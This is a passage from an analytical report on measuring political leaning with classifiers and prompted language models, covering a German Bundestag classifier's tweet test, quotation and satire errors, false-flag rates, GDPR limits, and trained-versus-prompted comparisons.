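The scores are least reliable for short posts, quotations and satire, because readers understand these partly from things outside the text, such as who is speaking and what came before. A few bad scores have little effect on an average over thousands of articles if the errors are random, but someone scoring a single post can't average out an error.

### Guessing the party behind a tweet

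Schneider and colleagues tested their classifiers on 535,200 political tweets by 597 members of the 20th and 21st Bundestag, with 89,200 tweets from each of the six parties. The label for each tweet is its author's party, because nobody had judged the leaning of the tweets themselves. Accuracy was 50% to 65% for short tweets and over 80% for tweets of 50 words or more. For tweets of at least 100 words, DeBERTa-large reached 0.864, and two versions of Gemma 2 reached 0.860 and 0.843.

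The paper does not define a correct answer, and the classifier gives a separate yes-or-no probability for each of the six parties. Because the paper describes the task as predicting a tweet's origin, an answer probably counts as correct if the author's party gets the highest probability. Random guessing would then be right for 17% of the tweets, and even 50% would be much better than chance. If the researchers instead counted all six yes-or-no decisions for each tweet, a classifier that always answered no would be right 83% of the time, and 0.864 would be a poor result.

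Even on the more favorable reading, the test does not show how far off the left–right scores are, because it counts every misclassified tweet as one error. If the classifier is certain that a Greens tweet comes from the SPD, the score is wrong by only 0.13, but if it is certain that a Die Linke tweet comes from the AfD, the score is wrong by 2, the full length of the scale.

### Why long tweets are easier

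A short post is harder to classify than a longer text because it contains fewer clues. Suppose a classifier chooses between two parties, and each clue points to the right one 60% of the time. If the classifier goes with the majority of five independent clues, it is right 68% of the time, and with 25 clues it is right 85% of the time. Real clues overlap, so the gain is smaller in practice. A short tweet may also depend on a news story or an earlier post that isn't in the classifier's input.

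Schneider and colleagues do not report how many tweets have at least 100 words, but there are probably few. X, formerly Twitter, offers posts longer than 280 characters as part of its paid Premium service. German words average about six letters in running text, so 280 characters hold about 40 words. The 0.864 therefore applies almost entirely to long posts from paying accounts, and the results for tweets of 50 words or more mostly apply to them too. A typical tweet is in the range where accuracy was 50% to 65%.

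The six parties have equal shares of the whole collection, but perhaps not of the long posts. If members of one party wrote 40% of the long posts, a classifier that always named that party would be right on 40% of them, compared with 17% of the whole collection. Such an imbalance could account for some of the rise in accuracy.

### A correlation of 0.96

Schneider and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 to 0.97 between tweet length and accuracy. The correlation must describe averages over groups of tweets, because the classifier gets a single tweet either right or wrong and only a group has an accuracy. It therefore doesn't mean that length almost determines whether the classifier gets a particular tweet right.

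Suppose accuracy rises steadily from 50% for the shortest tweets to 86% at 100 words, and the tweets are spread evenly over this range. The correlation between length and average accuracy at each length is exactly 1. For individual tweets, the correlation between length and a correct answer is only about 0.22, because the classifier still gets many short tweets right and many long ones wrong.

The groups also seem to overlap, because the horizontal axis in the figure by Schneider and colleagues shows the minimum number of words. Each point apparently includes all tweets of at least that length, so a tweet of 120 words would count toward the points at 10, 50 and 100 words. Neighboring points then share most of their tweets, which smooths the curve and tends to raise the correlation.

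If the points do overlap, the left end of the curve would show the accuracy for all 535,200 tweets, which may not be much above 50%. The result of over 80% from 50 words up would include far longer posts, so accuracy for tweets of 50 to 60 words is probably lower. Separate results for 1 to 10 words, 11 to 20 words and so on, with the number of tweets from each party in every group, would settle this.

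### Tweets by one party that others would applaud

The classifier was trained to predict which parties approve of a text, but the tweet test measures how well it identifies the author's party. Die Linke, the Greens and the SPD all support a minimum wage. If an SPD member tweets in favor of one, a perfect classifier would give all three parties a high probability, and its top choice would match the author's party only about a third of the time. For a tweet in favor of keeping the euro, which five parties support, it would be right a fifth of the time.

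A wrong answer in this test may still describe the text's political leaning accurately. The classifier may also get the answer right by using cues other than leaning, such as the names of party colleagues or a campaign slogan. It can even learn to identify a speaker's party from applause noted in the text, because a party nearly always applauds its own speakers and only sometimes applauds others.

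Although tweets are a new kind of text for the classifier, it may even have learned from speeches by the same people. The training speeches run from October 2017 to September 2024, and the 20th Bundestag sat from 2021 to 2025, so many of the politicians who wrote the test tweets must also have given speeches in the training data. Politicians repeat their favorite phrases.

A fairer test would use only members who entered parliament in 2025, after the last training speech. It would have to leave out the FDP, which lost all its seats in the election that year. To test approval rather than authorship, researchers could record which members of other parties reposted a tweet without comment, since that is the closest equivalent of applause on X. Neither test would show how the classifier handles ordinary users, who write about politics very differently from politicians.

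### Quoting is not agreeing

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A person who writes "Taxes are theft" uses the sentence to make a claim, while someone who writes "My uncle thinks taxes are theft" mentions the claim and may well disagree with it. The political content is the same in both, but a reader can learn what the writer thinks only from the first.

Schneider and colleagues give the example of a tweet quoting Svenja Schulze, a Social Democratic (SPD) politician: "Those who want human society must overcome male society." The tweet's author adds only the date and a remark that the sentence was, or still is, in the SPD's party program. A Social Democrat could post this with pride, and an AfD supporter could post it as proof that the SPD's views are absurd. The researchers write that their classifier will label the tweet left-wing because of the quotation alone.

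A careful reader who knows nothing else cannot place this tweet either. Its leaning is unknown, which is different from a score of 0. Knowing the author's identity would help most, but a classifier that relies on it is no longer measuring the text. It would also misjudge a conservative who quotes a Social Democrat and agrees.

A classifier trained on speeches and party statements can mistake the view in a quotation for the writer's own. The quoted sentence supplies most of the political vocabulary, and the only sign that the writer doesn't endorse it may be the quotation marks or a word like "supposedly". In the training data, most of the words in a text fit the parties that approve of it, so a model can reach a low loss without relying much on these signals.

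When someone often quotes opponents, these errors shift their average score toward the opponents' side. Suppose a conservative columnist's posts should average 0.50, but one in ten quotes a left-wing politician to mock them, and the classifier scores those posts at −0.70. The columnist's average falls to 0.38, and scoring more posts will not correct it.

News articles have the same problem on a larger scale, because reporters depend on quotations. *Assessing Partisan Traits of News Text Attributions* (2019) examines statements that newspapers attributed to Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and others. It warns that a favorable or unfavorable quotation is far from sufficient evidence of the writer's own leaning.

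### How often models confuse the two

The best measurements come from research on hate speech and misinformation. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied replies that repeat a harmful claim to refute it. Across 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply, the longest passage shared by the two averaged between three and four words.

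One study asked three language models whether each text used harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4, the best of them, misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation as uses. It misclassified only about 4% of the harmful statements as mentions. If political-leaning classifiers err in the same direction, most of their errors on quotations will come from attributing the quoted views to the writer.

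This confusion also affected moderation. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to find harmful posts, it wrongly flagged 16% of the replies it had earlier mistaken for uses, compared with 5% of the other replies. It did better when words such as "fake" or "lying" made the writer's disagreement obvious. The Schulze tweet has no such words, so it is one of the harder cases.

Quotation marks did not help GPT-4, which wrongly flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that had them and 10% of those that did not. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe. Judging from the percentages, only about 20 of these replies had quotation marks, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

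Yadav and Bhardwaj (*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, 2026) wrote a newer test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. In 72 of the pairs, one sentence uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns or merely mentions the same slur. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so a model that looks only at the slur would get half of the sentences right but none of the pairs.

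The best of five simple classifiers labeled 93% of these sentences correctly but only 82% of the pairs. It labeled all 72 harmless sentences correctly, and all its errors were slurs that it missed. GPT-4 tends to make the opposite error, so the direction of the error depends on the model and its training. A frontier language model got every pair right, but the sentences follow templates, and real posts are often less clear.

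No comparable test of leaning classifiers seems to exist, but one would be easy to build. A researcher could take 200 quotations from politicians and write two posts around each, one that agrees and one that objects. A classifier that scores only the quotation would give both posts about the same score. The share of pairs in which a classifier places the agreeing post closer to the politician's side would show how well it accounts for the text around the quotation.

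### "Property is theft" at 0.78

Gemma-2-9B's far-right score for Proudhon's slogan "Property is theft" is a different kind of error, because the slogan doesn't quote anyone. Schneider and colleagues note that some scholars have controversially described Proudhon as a forerunner of fascism, but that debate is about Proudhon, and most readers today would place the slogan itself on the left.

The two nouns may have contributed to the error, along with the lack of such slogans in Bundestag debates. Politicians often mention theft when they discuss crime, and they often mention property to defend it, so both words may be more common in speeches that the right applauds. A classifier that combines these associations without accounting for the slogan's meaning would score it as right-wing. This is only a guess, since nobody has examined how the model produced its score.

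The half-circle may also have made a weak signal look strong, because the score doesn't depend on the overall level of the probabilities. If the AfD has a probability of 0.84, the FDP 0.30 and the other parties 0, the score is 0.78. It is also 0.78 if the AfD has 0.028 and the FDP 0.010, although approval by any party is then very unlikely according to the classifier. The paper gives only the final score for the slogan, so readers can't tell whether its probabilities were high or low. A builder should publish the six probabilities with any score for a single text.

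### What is the right label for satire?

Satire often states the opposite of what the writer means, so a classifier that takes it literally will tend to put it on the wrong side. Very few studies have measured how often this happens. None of the studies of leaning classifiers described so far reports a separate result for satire, and Schneider and colleagues do not mention satire among the limitations of their model.

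Chatterjee and Bauer give one example of possible irony, from a dataset of tweets labeled by stance on feminism. The tweet mentions efforts to secure paid leave for both parents, includes the line "WHEN WILL THIS MADNESS STOP" and ends with a hashtag that calls feminism cruel. It is labeled "against". RoBERTa predicted "favor", but the versions with additional training predicted "against".

Chatterjee and Bauer count RoBERTa's prediction as an error and think a reader can tell which way the tweet leans. But the tweet also makes sense as a joke about people who hate feminism, since paid leave is an odd example of cruelty. On that reading, RoBERTa's prediction was right and the label was wrong. A classifier's accuracy on ironic texts means little if readers disagree about what the texts mean.

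This disagreement can extend to whether a speaker means what he says. Stephen Colbert used to play a conservative talk show host to make fun of such hosts. In an experiment reported in *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) asked 332 people about him. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny, but liberals were more likely to think he was being satirical, while conservatives were more likely to think he only pretended to joke and meant what he said.

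A transcript of the show could therefore have at least three labels. Its literal meaning is right-wing, its intended meaning is left-wing, and its perceived meaning depends on the viewer. If five liberals rate it −0.6 and five conservatives rate it 0.6, the average is 0, although none of them rated it as centrist. The intended meaning is the best choice if the score should reflect the judgment of a careful reader who knows who is speaking. A researcher who wants to predict a text's effect on its audience needs the perceived meaning instead. In both cases, the researcher should record the raters' politics and publish the individual ratings along with the average.

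Applause has an advantage with sarcasm because listeners respond to the intended meaning. When an AfD speaker sarcastically calls a Green proposal "a truly brilliant idea" and AfD members clap, the label is right even though the words are misleading. But Llama's summary could turn the sarcasm into plain praise for the proposal, and the text would then be labelled as having AfD approval when the AfD would reject it. Llama rewrites each speech five times, so one misunderstood joke can produce five wrong labels.

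### Filtering out satire first

A builder might try to remove satire with a separate classifier, as the politicalness filter removes recipes. Researchers usually train satire classifiers on proxy labels too, labeling everything from a satirical website as satire and everything from a newspaper as regular news, so the classifier can succeed by recognizing the website without learning to recognize satire.

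McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, tried to prevent this in German articles with adversarial training against a publication classifier, as Baly and colleagues did with outlets. The network became considerably worse at identifying publications but stayed about as good at detecting satire, so it seems it could find signs of satire other than a website's house style.

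The technique recovered more of the lost accuracy here than it did for political leaning, where Baly and colleagues recovered only about a fifth. But the satire test did not measure accuracy on individual social media jokes, which lack the form of a mock news report, so a filter that catches articles from a satirical website may still miss a short sarcastic reply.

### Abstaining when the text is not enough

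The simplest remedy is to give no score when the evidence is weak. A minimum length of 50 words would have kept accuracy on the politicians' tweets above 80%, but it would also exclude most ordinary posts. A builder can instead set a minimum for the highest party probability. This would exclude a slogan such as Proudhon's if all six probabilities were low, as well as many short posts without political clues, which the half-circle would otherwise tend to place slightly left of center.

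Abstaining helps only when the classifier's uncertainty reflects how ambiguous the text is. It would not catch the Schulze tweet, because a classifier can treat the quotation as the author's opinion with high confidence. The same goes for satire that closely imitates its target.

Leaving out uncertain posts also changes the average. The remaining posts will be longer and more openly partisan, so a group may look more extreme than it is. Anyone who leaves out uncertain posts should report the share omitted for each group.

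### Adding the thread or removing the quotation

The posts before and after a tweet often resolve the ambiguity. If the same account had posted "You can't make this up" a minute before the Schulze tweet, most readers would understand the quotation as mockery. Giving the classifier the whole thread could help in such cases.

Including the surrounding thread could also do harm. A reply that argues against an AfD politician would reach the classifier together with the politician's post, and the longer of the two might decide the score. The builder would have to mark which words are the author's and train the model on threads marked this way, which Bundestag speeches and Wahl-O-Mat statements do not provide. Adding the author's older posts is riskier still, because the classifier may then score the person's general politics instead of the post itself.

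Removing quoted text fails for a similar reason. Without the quotation, the Schulze tweet consists of a name, a date and a remark about the SPD's program. A classifier might still label it left-wing because of the party's name. Many quotations are also hard to find. *Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* (2022) explains that indirect quotations may paraphrase a speaker, and that only direct and mixed ones have quotation marks. A program that deletes everything between quotation marks will not remove "The minister said that property owners were thieves".

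In news, the choice of quotations is evidence of political leaning. A newspaper that quotes six opponents of a tax and no supporters has a leaning, even if the reporter never expresses an opinion. The German coders who rated articles for Maurer and colleagues therefore judged the position that an item conveyed as a whole, including the people it quoted. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) instead prompted GPT-5.2 not to score viewpoints that an author merely quotes. The model's ratings of ideological bias matched human labels for 80% of a sample of 25 articles and 75 summaries, but this figure does not show how well the model followed that instruction.

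A measure of a text's political leaning can reasonably include or exclude quotations, but builders have to choose one definition and use it throughout. A classifier that excludes quotations will label some texts differently from coders who counted them, even if both definitions are applied correctly.

### Models that reason before they answer

Schneider and colleagues attribute both the Schulze and Proudhon errors to using a classifier instead of a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. They would like a future version to explain its scores so that users can reject a score when its explanation is wrong.

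Gligorić and colleagues tried to reduce GPT-4's errors by changing the prompt, and their results give some support to this idea. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of harmless replies that GPT-4 wrongly flagged, followed by the percentage of harmful posts that it found.

| Prompt | Hate speech | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 8.9 / 80.0 | 10.2 / 92.0 |
| With an explanation of use and mention | 5.4 / 79.8 | 7.3 / 89.6 |
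| With examples | 5.0 / 79.8 | 5.3 / 86.1 |
| With both, reasoning step by step | 1.6 / 77.6 | 4.2 / 89.6 |

The last prompt cut false alarms by more than half for misinformation and by over 80% for hate speech, and GPT-4 missed only slightly more harmful posts. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 was in 2024, so they probably make fewer of these errors even with a plain question. But the task was also easier than scoring political leaning, because the replies in this dataset were written to contradict a claim, and most do so openly.

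No amount of reasoning can supply facts that are missing from the text, such as who posted the Schulze tweet. At best, a model can list the possible readings and decline to choose. A builder has to allow that answer, because a model prompted for a number between −1 and 1 will give one.

### When only 23% of flagged posts are far-right

Suppose a platform uses a classifier to find far-right posts, which make up 5% of all its posts. The classifier correctly labels 85% of far-right posts and 85% of other posts. Out of 10,000 posts, 500 are far-right, and the classifier flags 425 of them. It also flags 15% of the other 9,500 posts, which is 1,425. Only 23% of the 1,850 flagged posts are therefore far-right.

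In general, if a share $\pi$ of posts is far-right and the classifier is right with probability $a$ for both kinds, the share of flagged posts that really are far-right is

$$\frac{a\pi}{a\pi + (1-a)(1-\pi)}$$

The result is low because other posts outnumber far-right ones 19 to 1, so even a small error rate on the other posts produces many false alarms. To make 90% of its flags correct while still finding 85% of far-right posts, the classifier would have to reduce its false alarm rate from 15% to 0.5%.

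An accuracy of 85% is also optimistic. It is close to the German result for identifying politicians' parties from tweets of at least 100 words. If accuracy is 65% for both kinds of post, only 9% of the flags are correct.

Judging people by their posts makes the problem worse. Someone who writes 20 posts, none of them far-right, has a 96% chance of at least one false flag if the classifier is wrong 15% of the time and the errors are independent. Requiring at least ten flags would reduce this chance to about 1 in 4,000. But errors about the same person are often not independent. A journalist who documents far-right slogans, or an activist who argues against them, may be falsely flagged every day for the same reason, so a system meant to find extremists could repeatedly single out people who oppose them.

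### Filtering the news and watching dissenters

Schneider and colleagues describe two ways others could misuse their models. Readers could hide all news beyond a certain score to avoid views they dislike. Institutions could monitor live social media streams to identify people who express dissenting opinions. The researchers reject discrimination based on political views and write that nobody should use the classifier to evaluate individuals or rely on it to block texts without further checks.

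The researchers' other suggestions do not fit well with these warnings. They write in the introduction that researchers can approximate individuals' ideology from their tweets, and they later recommend the classifier for categorizing authors. They also propose a browser plugin that shows the bias of every newspaper a reader visits, but with very little extra programming the same plugin could hide those newspapers. They present their openness about data and models as a safeguard. Openness lets others find errors, but it also gives the models to anyone who wants to misuse them.

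A reader who misuses a classifier to filter the news mostly harms themselves, by missing articles that quote the other side or report on it fairly. A person under surveillance may lose a job or attract police attention because of a score they have never seen. Better accuracy would reduce the harm to the reader but could make surveillance more harmful, since it would help a government find its critics.

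Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions, with limited exceptions that include explicit consent, data that the person has clearly made public, and research under certain safeguards. Police and prosecutors follow a separate directive, which allows such processing only where strictly necessary.

A score that a classifier infers from someone's posts very likely falls under this protection. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a Lithuanian case that the prohibition also covers data that indirectly reveal sensitive facts. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. An operator therefore can't avoid the prohibition by arguing that the classifier is often wrong.

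The exception for public data is harder to apply. A member of parliament who tweets a party slogan has clearly made a political opinion public. A private user who complains about nursery fees has published the complaint, but not the score of −0.33 that a classifier might derive from it. Anyone who wants to store such scores for named users needs a legal basis before collecting the posts, and a public account may not provide one.

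## Choosing between a trained classifier and a prompted language model

A researcher can also score texts without training a classifier, by asking a general language model such as GPT or Claude where a text stands between left and right. This requires no proxy labels, and the same model can score a tweet, a speech or a newspaper article. But the researcher has no record of what determines how the model separates left from right.

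### Asking and averaging

Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, gave a model a tweet by a member of the US Congress and asked for a number from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or "NA" if the tweet had no political content. The "NA" option serves as a politicalness filter. For party manifestos, they asked about each sentence separately and averaged the numbers.

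Le Mens and Gallego also tried putting a whole British manifesto into one prompt. This worked about as well as averaging sentence scores for economic policy but less well for social policy, and GPT-4 Turbo returned no social-policy score for two of the manifestos. They suspect that averaging did better partly because the human coders behind the reference scores had also worked sentence by sentence.

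*Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* (Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes language models as a replicable alternative to expert readers. Benoit and colleagues found that the models' estimates for coalition governments' policy declarations fit standard theories of government formation better than hand-coded estimates did. This is indirect evidence of the estimates' accuracy, since the theories could be wrong and the models were probably trained on text about them.

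### A million party labels against a prompt

Le Mens and Gallego also compared prompting with a classifier trained on proxy labels. They trained BERT on about a million tweets by members of Congress, using the author's party as the label. They tested both methods on 899 newer tweets, each rated by about 20 Americans who saw only the text.

GPT-4 Turbo's scores correlated with the readers' ratings at 0.94 and GPT-4o's at 0.92, compared with 0.78 for BERT. The gap was larger within a party. Among Democrats' tweets, the correlation was 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for BERT. A classifier can't learn much from party labels about political differences within a party, because a moderate Democrat's tweets get the same label as a radical one's.

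The comparison favors the prompted models because they answered "NA" for many tweets. Of the 899 tweets, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 469 and GPT-4o 557, while BERT scored all of them. A second, fairer analysis by Le Mens and Gallego covers the 598 tweets that at least 15 readers considered political, and measures how well each model predicts a single reader's rating. GPT-4o scored 524 of these tweets and reached a correlation of 0.70, while BERT reached 0.63 on all 598. The tweets GPT-4o scored were slightly easier, since agreement between two readers was 0.55 on them and 0.53 on the full set, but that accounts for only a small part of the gap. Llama 3 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, also scored all 598 tweets and tied with BERT.

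BERT dates from 2018 and the prompted models from 2024 or earlier. Both kinds of model have improved since then, so the size of the gap today is unknown.

### When the training labels match the test

Golub and Padó reported the opposite result in July 2026. Their trained sentence classifiers reached a rank correlation of 0.88 with the manifestos' RILE scores, compared with 0.67 for Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters that they prompted but did not train. On the cultural axis, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.53.

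This result does not settle how proxy-trained classifiers compare with the strongest models of 2026, because human coders made the training labels and Olmo 3 is small. Golub and Padó used one simple prompt and treat the result mainly as a sign that language models do not immediately outclass trained classifiers. The classifiers were also trained on about a million examples labeled under the coding scheme that produced the reference scores. A prompted model can interpret a sentence sensibly and still break the scheme's rules, for instance by not counting a remark in favor of peace as left-wing. Olmo's size probably doesn't fully explain the result, since Golub and Padó note that Benoit and colleagues, with a much more elaborate setup, reached correlations of only 0.57 and 0.68 on two policy scales from the same manifesto project.

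*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) provides a partial comparison using AllSides articles. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 50 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 55. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 72. If the training and test articles came from the same outlets, source leakage could explain part of that gain.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) compares GPT-4o with older classifiers at inferring the politics of people who post on a debate site, rather than the leaning of the text itself. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) shows how much training can help with a narrow coding task, though the task is recognizing types of conflict event, not political leaning.

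| Study | Task | Training and test labels | Trained | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golub and Padó | Manifestos, left to right | Same kind | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Chatterjee | Leaning of news articles | Same kind | 72 | 50 and 55 |
| *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* | Conflict events | Same kind | 73% to 80% | 66% at best |
| *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* | Alignment of authors | Same kind | 0.62 | 0.65 |
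| Le Mens and Gallego | Leaning of tweets | Party labels, readers' ratings | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The rows use different measures, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. The trained classifier did better in three of the four cases where its training labels were of the same kind as the test labels. The fourth case used simple classifiers based on word counts. The prompted model did clearly better when the classifier had been trained on party labels but was tested against readers' judgments. Someone who trains a classifier on applause or outlet labels but wants it to match a careful reader's judgment faces the same mismatch. No published study seems to have repeated this comparison with the strongest models of late 2026.

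### Scores that depend on the scale

A prompted score also depends on the numeric scale the researcher asks for. In October 2026, *Change the Number, Change the Answer* reported scores on 16 scales for 1,700 sentences from US news. The scales differed in length and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. Changing just one of these features moved 13% to 15% of the sentences into a different category of left, center or right, and a detailed scoring guide did not help.

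The five models were recent but mostly cheap versions, run at their lowest reasoning setting. More reasoning made the open models slightly more stable. A researcher who asks for a score from −1 to 1 still can't assume that it will match a converted score from 0 to 100, but can easily check by scoring a sample on both scales. The builder of a trained classifier also chooses a scale, but can store the class probabilities and convert them to another scale without rerunning the model.

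### Praise for Trump and the size of an effect

Chatterjee used 9,830 AllSides articles to estimate how much an article's sentiment toward a topic affects the leaning that people or models assign to it. More positive sentiment toward Donald Trump, for example, moved the label to the right.

The table shows this effect when sentiment toward Trump rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile. A value of 1 would be a full step from left to center or from center to right.

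| Who labeled the articles | Shift to the right |
|---|---|
| AllSides experts | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 |

Across topics, the effect estimated with the untrained models was roughly two to three times the human one. Such a model may place a factual report of a bad week for Trump too far left. The experts' estimate is uncertain, since its confidence interval just includes zero. Llama also supplied the sentiment scores for all four rows, so its errors on sentiment and leaning may be related, but that does not explain the larger effect for GPT-4o-mini.

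### Several models as a panel

Using several models can reveal when one of them disagrees with the others. Corti and Siraj (2026), in *How Green Is Your Manifesto?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every sentence of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European election on environmental protection and climate change. For the 25 parties with comparable expert ratings, the rank correlations with those ratings were 0.82 and 0.86.

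The panel got the order of the parties largely right but placed them too far toward the green end, by 0.74 and 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Corti and Siraj think the main reason is that manifestos promise more than parties deliver, while experts judge what parties do. That is plausible, but at least some of the gap must come from the models, because they were given the same sentences and still differed. On environmental protection, Claude was 0.48 points above the experts and the other two models were 0.87 above.

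Disagreement within the panel was only weakly correlated with error (0.36 and 0.43). Some of the disagreement was over which sentences were relevant, rather than what positions they expressed. GPT-4o labeled 4% of the sentences relevant, while Claude and Gemini labeled about a quarter of them relevant, so some of GPT-4o's averages rest on very few sentences.

Agreement between models can also mislead, because models that learned from similar texts can share the same mistake, which agreement statistics can't detect. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) used nine models from eight laboratories to place political parties and figures from the Middle East and North Africa. Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 to 0.87. But in a small pilot, giving one model source documents changed its placements more than switching to another model did. The nine models may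 therefore have agreed on a reputation that the documents only partly support.

### Sorting the texts that train language models

Few proxy-trained classifiers would suit text as mixed as the web pages, books and dialogues used to train language models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political leaning of this text in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. Fine-tuned classifiers did not perform well on it, so they prompted two open models instead, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B. The pair reached a macro-F1 of 0.73 on news articles that people had labeled individually.

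The models labeled more documents left-leaning than right-leaning in every collection, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. In the largest sample, which had about 474,000 documents, they labeled 3.8% left, 2.2% right and the rest neutral. If they had mislabeled 2% of the neutral documents as left or right, those errors would make up about a third of the documents labeled left or right. If most of the errors were neutral documents labeled left, they could produce much of the imbalance.

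Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from news outlets with known ratings, without using the classifier, and found an imbalance in the same direction in the three collections they could check. An outlet's rating is poor evidence about a single article, but these counts are a useful check on the classifier because they have different faults.

### The model's own leaning

Language models tend to favor left-leaning policies when researchers ask them about politics. Ceron and colleagues found this leaning in the models they tested, whose positions on eight issues had an average correlation of 0.88 with the positions in their training data. A model with this leaning might treat left-wing opinions as ordinary and label them neutral. The pair of models in the same study identified 75% of right-leaning news articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones. This difference is consistent with such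 a bias, although the human labels could also be responsible.

A language model that leans one way politically can still recognize positions on the other side. GPT-4o ranked Republicans' tweets about as well as Democrats', with correlations with readers' scores of 0.66 and 0.68. But a correlation stays the same if the model shifts every score by the same amount, so researchers should also report the average difference between the model's scores and readers' scores, and correct it with a hand-labeled sample.

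A trained classifier has this problem too. It starts from a pretrained language model, and Schneider and colleagues used Llama to rewrite their training texts.

### Remembering who said what

A language model may label a famous speech or manifesto using associations with the party from its training data, rather than the text itself. This resembles source leakage, except that the model learned about the source during pretraining. Corti and Siraj's prompts instructed the models not to use party identity but included the party's name above every batch of sentences. They plan to repeat the test without the names.

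In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested what seven language models could recall about party manifestos without being given the text. The questions covered how much emphasis eight Japanese and South Korean parties had placed on various issues. The models correctly picked which of four parties had emphasized an issue most 58% of the time, compared with 22% for always guessing the same party. When placing a single party on a four-step scale of emphasis, they were right 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always giving the same answer.

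So a model can put parties in roughly the right order from memory alone, even if it gets their positions wrong. A high rank correlation for well-known parties is therefore weak evidence that the model used the text. Corti and Siraj's results, which have a good order but the wrong level, match what memory would produce. Manifestos that promise too much would produce the same pattern. Attia and Chudziak studied emphasis rather than leaning, so the parallel is not exact.

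The best reply to the memory objection is to test the model on texts it can't have seen. The tweets in Le Mens and Gallego's test were newer than GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 still reached a correlation of 0.90 on the 614 it scored. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had slightly higher correlations, but their training data run to late 2023 and might include some of those tweets, so GPT-4's figure is safer to rely on. For older texts, a researcher can remove names and slogans and check how much the scores change.

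### One model judging another

Prompting becomes circular when one language model's judgment is the standard for measuring another's bias, because the test will find no slant if both models share it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares articles about 1,394 politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the language model Grok. It takes the politicians' ideology from expert ratings of their parties, because scores from a language model would have introduced the suspected bias into the measurement.

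Vlahos and colleagues used four language models to judge whether each article was neutral. The models differed widely in strictness, with Claude rating 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%. All four found Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia. One of them was Grok, which wrote Grokipedia, so models do not always rate their own text as more neutral. The four models could still share a slant, and the researchers had not yet compared the ratings with human ones.

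A classifier trained on applause or party questionnaires is a good way to check a prompted language model's results. Its labels come from politicians, so its mistakes should differ from those of the prompted model. If both methods find the same bias, a shared slant is a less likely explanation.

### Labels written by a language model

A builder can also combine the two methods by having a large language model label several thousand texts and then training a small classifier on those labels. Researchers often call these silver labels, to distinguish them from the "gold" labels that people provide. They are best treated as another kind of proxy label, since they record how a model classified each text.

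Labels from a large language model have two advantages over outlet labels. The model can label the kind of text the builder wants to score. It can also give different labels to two articles from the same newspaper, especially if the builder hides the newspaper's name. Baly and colleagues' triplet training requires such pairs.

The noise in silver labels is systematic, though. If the large model gives too much weight to praise of Trump, the small one will learn to do the same, and a test against more silver labels will score the error as correct. Chatterjee concludes that such labels may be reliable for the presence and direction of effects on partisan topics but not for their size. Anyone building a classifier therefore still needs hand-labeled texts to test it.

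### Cost, repeat runs and changing parties

Prompting a language model costs much less than paying people to rate texts. Le Mens and Gallego paid $1.50 to score 900 tweets with GPT-4 and £1,626 for the human ratings. *How to Train Your Stochastic Parrot* likewise reports results comparable to expert and crowd coding at a fraction of the cost. But the cost and time of prompting both grow with the number of texts. At one second per article, a single model would take 116 days to process the 10 million German newspaper articles one at a time. Running many copies at once reduces the time but not the cost. A small trained classifier costs more at the start but much less per text.

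A trained classifier is also easier to rerun. Its builder can save the weights and get the same scores years later. A company can change or withdraw a prompted language model at any time, and even a fixed version may not give identical answers twice, which is why Corti and Siraj archived the raw output. Open models avoid most of these problems. Le Mens and Gallego recommend them whenever tests show no loss of accuracy, and *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) suggests that this will often hold for political texts. Open models also let a researcher keep sensitive posts on a local computer.

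Prompted models are better at explaining a single score. Corti and Siraj required a short quotation from the manifesto for every sentence score, so a reader can check whether the words support it. The quotation is useful evidence, but a model can pick a plausible phrase for a score it reached another way. The half-circle classifier gives six party probabilities, which show who would probably approve of a text but not why.

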